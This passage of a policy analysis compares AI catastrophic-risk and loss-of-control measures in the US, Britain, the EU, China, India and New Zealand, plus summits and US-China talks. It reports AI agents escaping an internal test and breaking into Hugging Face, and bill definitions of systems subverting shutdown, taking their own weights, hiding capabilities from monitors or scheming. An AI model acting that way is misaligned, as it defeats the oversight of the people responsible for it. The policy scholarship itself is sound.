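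The laws are also evidence against the simplest version of the wealth-and-power view. California has more to lose than any other state if AI companies leave, and it regulated them anyway. But its governor had first rejected the more expensive bill, and the disclosure rules the state then adopted cost a large developer very little.

### The effort to override state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opens by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding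 from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needs the courts or Congress. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years. In exchange it offered $100 million a year for CAISI and federal duties that the Institute for Law & AI compares to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

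Since then, the argument has been over whether federal rules should be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Representative Ted Lieu would accept federal law displacing weaker state rules but would reject a ceiling. On November 9 he asked companies whether they would rather have one federal regulator or 50 state ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His question suggests how state laws could lead to a federal one, since a developer that faces dozens of different safety laws has a commercial reason to want a single national law, even a fairly strict one.

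### The main bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, 2026. Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
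|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger developers | Any person or organisation |
| Main duty | Keep the ability to shut the system down, and report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo outside audits | Don't build superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new agency has rules |
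| Government can stop a system | After an incident | On a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Before anyone builds it |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and criminal charges for wilful violations | 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
| December 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee | In two House committees | Introduced, with long odds |

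Among the bills that stop short of a ban, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) focuses most directly on loss of control. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This includes a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism, obtains its own model weights without permission, or hides its capabilities or intentions from a monitor. If such an incident happened, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to slow the system or turn it off. The company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime.

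Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The text has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before the disclosure, so the proposal was ready before the event that drew attention to it, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

The bill might not have covered the breach. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in an internal test when they escaped. It also covers only technology that a company sells to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's computers were not, and that the agents also used a version of GPT that was already on sale. Still, a bill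 about losing control should clearly cover the most famous example of it, especially since a company is quite likely to lose control of a new model while testing it.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap because it covers development and internal use. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a definition of catastrophic risk close to California's, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion and a similar list of ways a model might cause them. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one.

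The verifier would usually test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a form of cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and each life is valued at $10 million. A 1 percent chance that the model kills 50 people means half a death on average, or $5 million, so the model passes easily. A 1 percent chance that it kills 10 million people means 100,000 deaths on average, or $1 trillion, so it fails. The test therefore gives enormous weight to the worst outcomes if the verifier is willing to put a number on them, but a verifier who treats them as too speculative to count would approve almost any model.

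Congress could not sensibly pass both bills as they stand. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce Department orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, while the kill-switch bill would give a similar power to Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On November 19 Trahan published a revised summary describing a version that would keep the more protective state laws, but no revised bill text had appeared by the end of the month. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original bill. The Republican sponsors may not accept a version that leaves strict state laws in place.

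The superintelligence ban is the only one of these bills whose main purpose is to prevent human extinction or disempowerment. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the banned technology as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The first part of the definition is so broad that a model that already writes software and proves theorems better than most people arguably meets it, and critics could reasonably say that the bill bans products now on sale. A narrower definition would be easier to defend but would give companies more room to argue that their systems fell outside it. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils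 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes one of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

Other bills are narrower. A U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced AI to submit to evaluation by the Department of Energy. It defines loss of control and "scheming", meaning attempts by an AI system to deceive the people in charge of it. Moran's own proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require some developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department.

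All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants to pass the kill switch bill before then. He may have a better chance afterwards, because Democrats are about to control the House, and on November 18 House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. The president could still veto the bill.

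### Loss of control and misuse

The measures now or soon to be in effect look rather different when loss of control and extinction are considered separately from misuse by people. The numbers are levels of uptake.

| Measure | Loss of control or extinction | Misuse | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | 3 | 3 | In force |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | 4 | 4 | Revoked January 2025 |
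| AI Action Plan, 2025 | 1 | 1 | Current policy |
| Defence act, section 1535, 2025 | 3, in part | 3, in part | Report due January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None apparent | 3 | In force, voluntary for companies |
| Controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | None apparent | 4 | Lifted the same month |
| California's SB 53 | 4 | 4 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 4 | 4 | Takes effect January 2027 |

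The federal government has been more willing to act against misuse than against loss of control, and its rules on biological research and chips fit that pattern. This is close to what the wealth-and-power view predicted. A more innocent explanation for part of the pattern is that officials have spent decades dealing with hackers and weapons, and already have agencies and laws for the purpose. They had nothing comparable for a machine that disobeys its maker, and creating a new legal power takes much longer than using an existing one. That would explain a delay, but not why Trump removed, and did not replace, the one federal rule that covered loss of control.

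### What survived the change of president

Legal form may partly explain what survived. A president can quickly revoke an executive order, but only Congress can repeal a statute, so Biden's order is gone and the 2022 Act is still law. But a statute doesn't guarantee that what it creates will last. Congress also created the White House pandemic office by law, in the same month as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and the Trump administration still closed it for a time. The assessment due every ten years may have survived partly because it requires so little of anyone that nobody has had a reason to attack it.

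A measure's subject also seems to affect whether it survives or returns. CAISI had no statute of its own to protect it, but it outlasted the order that had shaped its work, after officials renamed it and gave it a list of familiar national security risks. DNA screening returned, as did government access to new models in 2026, though that access covers only cyber capabilities and requires the companies' agreement. In each case the revived policy protects the country from hostile people. The requirement to report whether a model could evade human control has not returned.

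The presidency has changed hands only once since AI became a major political issue, and the new president had campaigned on revoking his predecessor's order, so this is weak evidence for any general rule. Partisanship alone could explain much of the reversal. The state laws will soon provide another case. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor cannot repeal SB 53 without the legislature, but Congress could override it with a single clause in a federal bill.

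## Whether other governments and international bodies take it up

In May 2025 a group of researchers in Athens concluded that the official AI documents of 11 countries and the European Union did not address artificial general intelligence. If they were right, hardly any government had a policy on the systems that most worry people who fear losing control of AI. But their conclusion depends heavily on which documents they read, and some governments had already done more about these systems than the researchers noticed.

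### What word counts can show

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (2025), Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues examined laws, strategies and proposals from Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, Britain, the United States and the EU. They counted how often ten terms appeared, including "risk", "safe", "privacy", "liability" and "ethic". "AGI" was not one of the ten. They report separately that it appears in none of the AI laws they examined, but don't explain how they searched for it.

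"Risk" made up 0.885 percent of the words in the EU's AI Act and 0.046 percent of those in the Chinese documents. This nineteenfold difference doesn't show that Europeans are that much more worried, because "high-risk" is a legal category in the Act and the word recurs whenever the Act deals with something like software that ranks job applicants. A word count also can't distinguish the risk of extinction from the risk of a wrong credit score.

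The choice of documents is a bigger problem. For the United States, the group used two memos on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. Their Indian documents include an information technology law from 2000. Their Chinese list includes a rule on AI in weather forecasting but omits the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which warns that AI might try to seize control from humans. For Britain, they used a plan for economic growth and a bill the government had not sponsored. They left out the National AI Strategy of 2021, in which the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) had praised that sentence in advice to the Cabinet Office.

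Searching for one phrase also misses officials who use a different one. Russia's AI strategy, which is on the group's list, refers to "strong" AI, an older term for much the same idea.

Koundouri and colleagues acknowledge that AGI has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to judge whether existing policies cover it. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the term was rare in AI laws and in rules for the public sector by early 2025. They are hopeful that governments will cope, partly because the number of academic papers on AI law is growing faster than the number on AGI. This is a weak reason for hope because policymakers don't have to read those papers.

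In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) closely read 22 European strategies, totalling 1,068 pages. One of the researchers also observed three drafting committees over six months. They found that the strategies repeatedly pair fear with hope to create a sense of urgency. Belgium's, for example, promises that AI will leave people more time for family and creativity, then warns that the country is "at risk of falling behind".

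One policy adviser said that a country's president had imposed a rhetoric of fear about missing the next industrial revolution. Another complained of media "hysteria" about AI. If the strategies' drafters wanted to calm the public, their silence about catastrophe may not show what they privately believed. The strategies also date from 2017 to early 2020, before ChatGPT, so this 2026 analysis can't show how European governments think now.

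Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe earlier research which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They also describe the EU's AI Act as a law about present harms rather than speculative future ones, which is true of most of the Act but not of its rules for the largest models.

### Britain

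The British government has published warnings about AI and extinction for longer than most governments. In 2014 its chief scientific adviser included a chapter by Beckstead and Ord in the evidence for an annual report on innovation. Beckstead and Ord discussed a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI at 8 percent, though only 29 of the 100 people invited had replied. They also described a 2009 panel of about 20 leading researchers who were sceptical that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Because neither source could rule out the danger, Beckstead and Ord recommended that the government include it in its horizon scanning.

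The volume carries a disclaimer that its contents are not government policy, so this counts as a mention, level 1 on the uptake scale. The 2021 strategy went slightly further, with a promise that the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks.

The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, has been slower to adapt. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the classified assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an annual likelihood below one in 100,000. It treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than as a possible sudden emergency.

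The two-year limit probably matters more than the likelihood limit. Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century is about one in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the minimum likelihood. But an official who accepted that estimate and expected the danger in 2032 would still have to leave the risk off the register. Pandemics are much easier to include because they have happened before. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

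Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments plan around what they need to be able to do in any scenario. In their example, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Even if officials disagree about how likely this is, they can work out now who would detect it, which agency would take charge and whether anyone could legally order a shutdown. In a trial, the researchers found that existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber emergency but were much less ready for a loss of control over AI. The trial covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two people rating each, and the researchers treat the results as illustrative.

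Britain tried to lead the international response to AI in 2023. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told the UN that a coming summit would address the danger of "losing control of the machines", according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration did not oblige anyone to pass a law, but the British technology secretary said in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* that it committed the signatories to understanding the risks better and affirmed that they needed to address them.

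Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute that month. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Ministers explicitly dropped bias and free speech from its work, but the institute kept studying long-term risks such as loss of control. That July, it and its partners announced a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute cannot require companies to submit models for testing.

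Prime Minister Andy Burnham returned to the subject on November 30, 2026, warning that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a "dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

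Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

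He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The November Budget provided £500 million in total for cyber defence, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't include the share for testing.

The cybersecurity bill that Burnham promised to pass would toughen the rules for essential services and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill was already before Parliament when he made the promise, days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected had involved AI tools. He asked AI developers only to be "transparent and responsible". Washington has also preferred binding rules for threats from hostile people and voluntary arrangements for the risk that AI systems might act against instructions.

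Britain's grade therefore depends on whether funding counts. Its standing institution meets level 3, and its fund for alignment research meets level 4 because it is a dedicated budget. But no AI developer in Britain has to do anything differently because of the risk of losing control of AI. Level 4 covers both binding rules and research funds, which is a weakness of the scale because they are very different kinds of commitment.

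### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places special, legally binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

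The EU's AI Act does not mention AGI, but its introductory text lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers that developers should consider. An accompanying code of practice from July 2025 explicitly names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Most leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta refused.

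This is level 4 on loss of control. However, as in California, a company that follows the code proposes its own limit on acceptable risk, though the Commission can challenge it. The duties also don't require anyone to think decades ahead. The EU's 2001 directive on engineered crops, which refers to "cumulative long-term effects", is more demanding in that respect.

In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. An amendment that came into force on July 27 delayed these duties until December 2027, the National Law Review reported. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices are delayed until August 2028. The EU therefore delayed protections against present harms but kept the duties on systemic risk, which suggests that the Act does not ignore speculative dangers such as catastrophe.

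This does not show that European officials care most about catastrophe. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and thousands of European businesses would have had to comply with the high-risk rules. The systemic-risk rules apply to a handful of developers, most of them American, so a supporter of the wealth-and-power view would also expect Europe to accept them. A better test would be whether the EU still enforced the rules strictly against France's Mistral if that company became one of the world's leading developers.

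### China

Chinese official documents describe loss of control more vividly than European ones. The AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national standards committee under China's internet regulator, warns that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version in September 2025 gave more attention to preventing this.

The framework has no legal force. China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern the content it produces. Koundouri and colleagues describe a system in which providers must register and follow strict content controls, but mainly assess themselves and are not required to undergo outside testing. A change to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to monitor and assess AI risks, but does not single out loss of control. China is therefore at level 2 (official assessment) on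 loss of control, though it has had level 4 rules on AI-generated content since 2023.

The framework may still lead to binding rules. Chinese standards committees often publish guidance that regulators later make compulsory, as they did in 2025 with labels on AI-generated content. But "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. Officials have long wanted "secure and controllable" technology, which partly means technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. The government also censors chatbots, which gives it other reasons to want them to obey.

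China's rules for biology are much stricter than its rules for AI. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research and development by risk and requires approval or registration for the more dangerous work. One likely reason is that China had just been through the start of a pandemic, while AI escaping control has not yet caused a large disaster.

### New Zealand and India

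Most countries have no leading AI developer to regulate. *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) surveyed what New Zealand had done by the end of 2019. Public bodies were working on biased algorithms, the future of jobs and harmful online content. The work on harmful content followed a focusing event, the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019, which the gunman broadcast live. Boyd and Wilson found no adequate policy on AI's potential to worsen nuclear or biological threats, or on AGI.

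They didn't consider AGI a pressing concern at the time. They wanted policymakers to agree on when to start thinking about it and which signs should make them start sooner, which would have required almost no resources. In 2025 the government published a national strategy that mainly encouraged businesses to use AI and included no new AI law.

New Zealand has been cautious about genetic modification. A 1996 law required approval before anyone developed or released a genetically modified organism, and regulators applied it very strictly. Officials can stop a modified plant that could spread across the country's farmland at the border. They have no comparable way to stop a Californian company from training an AI model, so it may be reasonable for them to spend their time on problems they can affect.

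India's population is nearly 300 times as large, and its priorities come from a different problem. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for classifying AI risks in India, explains that the state sees AI mainly as a tool for national development. The proposal therefore counts a lost benefit as a risk. By this standard, an AI tool for agriculture has failed if it helps large farms but not smallholders with poor internet connections. The proposal also includes dangers that foreign lists tend to omit, such as caste bias and welfare systems that exclude speakers of less common languages.

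They define an AI safety risk as one that a new version of the system could conceivably remove. This test is practical for an official buying software, but it excludes broad social effects such as lost jobs, which they call some of the "most existential threats posed by AI." The first version of their database covers only education and lending. The team is mostly academic and does not speak for the government.

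The Indian government's November 2025 AI guidelines list loss of control as a risk, but they favour innovation over restraint and create no new legal duties. India has been quicker to make binding rules on deepfakes, which already cause trouble there.

| Government | Highest level on loss of control, December 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 4 | Binding duties on developers of the largest models |
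| Britain | 4, by budget only | Research fund and the AI Security Institute |
| China | 2 | Safety framework without legal force |
| India | 1 | Voluntary guidelines |
| New Zealand | 1 | Signature on an international statement |

### Summits and the United Nations

New Zealand signed that statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the next after Bletchley. In it, ministers from 27 countries, including India but not China, and the EU recognised severe risks from AI that might evade human oversight, deceive people or copy itself without permission. This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration.

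Later summits moved away from safety. Bletchley had hosted the "AI Safety Summit", but France called its February 2025 meeting the "AI Action Summit", and India called its February 2026 meeting the "AI Impact Summit". The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The American vice president warned against excessive regulation in his speech there, while Britain complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

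In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments promised to consider the interests of people not yet born and to manage the risks of new technologies. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, in which governments warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks". Neither document is legally binding. Governments will review the Declaration in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028, but until then nobody has to show that it has changed a decision. The best-known duty to consider future generations is in Wales and dates from 2015.

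The UN has done more to assess AI than to restrain it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a standing scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI each year. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside its scope. The UN set up a similar panel to assess climate research in 1988, and governments took nine more years to agree on the first binding national limits on emissions.

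At a Security Council meeting on September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to write shared rules for AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted fast, shared reports of incidents.

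Others at the meeting suspected that safety would become an excuse to keep AI from them. Pakistan's foreign minister warned against measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan had helped to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, recalled that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using those models to defend it. The team used an open Chinese model instead. So a country without its own AI industry can have a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to oppose rules that favour a few closed models.

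### The United States and China

President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But that same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier in New York for what China's commerce ministry called their countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

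On September 24 Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later President Xi Jinping said beside him at the White House that AI must stay "always under human control". China's official account added that the two countries could continue their dialogue and work together against misuse, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and still disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

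*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer once approved the software that chooses the strikes. Even the stricter version would not address the risk of a civilian company losing control of a model. The US rule on Chinese access to computing power took effect in the same week, so the friendlier language did not lead Washington to relax its controls.

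The incident channel, so far only a proposal, is the more promising idea because it would give particular officials something to do. In a crisis, an American official could use it to tell Beijing that an attack on a Chinese network came from an escaped AI agent and not from the US armed forces. That would be useful even to two governments that cared only about their own power, which may be why the idea came up.

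### From international language to national duties

International language about AI has led to a few legal duties, but mostly indirectly. The clearest evidence is in the EU's AI Act, where a sentence about "issues of control" refers to dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", so European legislators were borrowing from discussions elsewhere. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California law and the EU's code of practice have since called for much the same thing, backed by penalties. But some companies had written such frameworks before Seoul, and legislators could have copied those instead.

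South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, now has a law that requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks. Its parliament had been debating AI bills for years before the summit, so the summit may have added little. New Zealand and India signed the same text as South Korea but imposed no such duty. The countries that acted either had AI developers to regulate or had markets large enough to influence foreign developers.

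In biology, policies have spread more directly, through binding international law. The treaty that banned biological weapons in 1975 requires each member to take whatever measures are needed to enforce the ban at home. Britain had already passed a law for this purpose in 1974, and the United States followed with an act of 1989. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. The resolution also set up a committee to which governments report what they have done. Many poorer countries were slow to comply, although they are legally required to.

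None of the AI statements requires governments to adopt domestic measures. The Bletchley and Seoul texts recognise dangers and encourage cooperation, and each government decides for itself what the promises about future generations require. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, does require its parties to adopt domestic measures, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

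Amodei's proposed ban would also add less than it seems to, because the 1975 treaty already forbids countries from making biological weapons, with or without AI. The treaty has no way to check that they comply, and the Soviet Union exploited this for years. Checking would be harder still for AI, since inspectors would need access to data centres and models that companies and armies want to keep secret.

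If the Manchester Compact only declares that humans must remain in control, nearly every government, including China's, could sign it without changing anything. It could instead require each member to pass a law and report on it, as Resolution 1540 does, but Burnham would then have to persuade a US president who has rejected global rules on AI.
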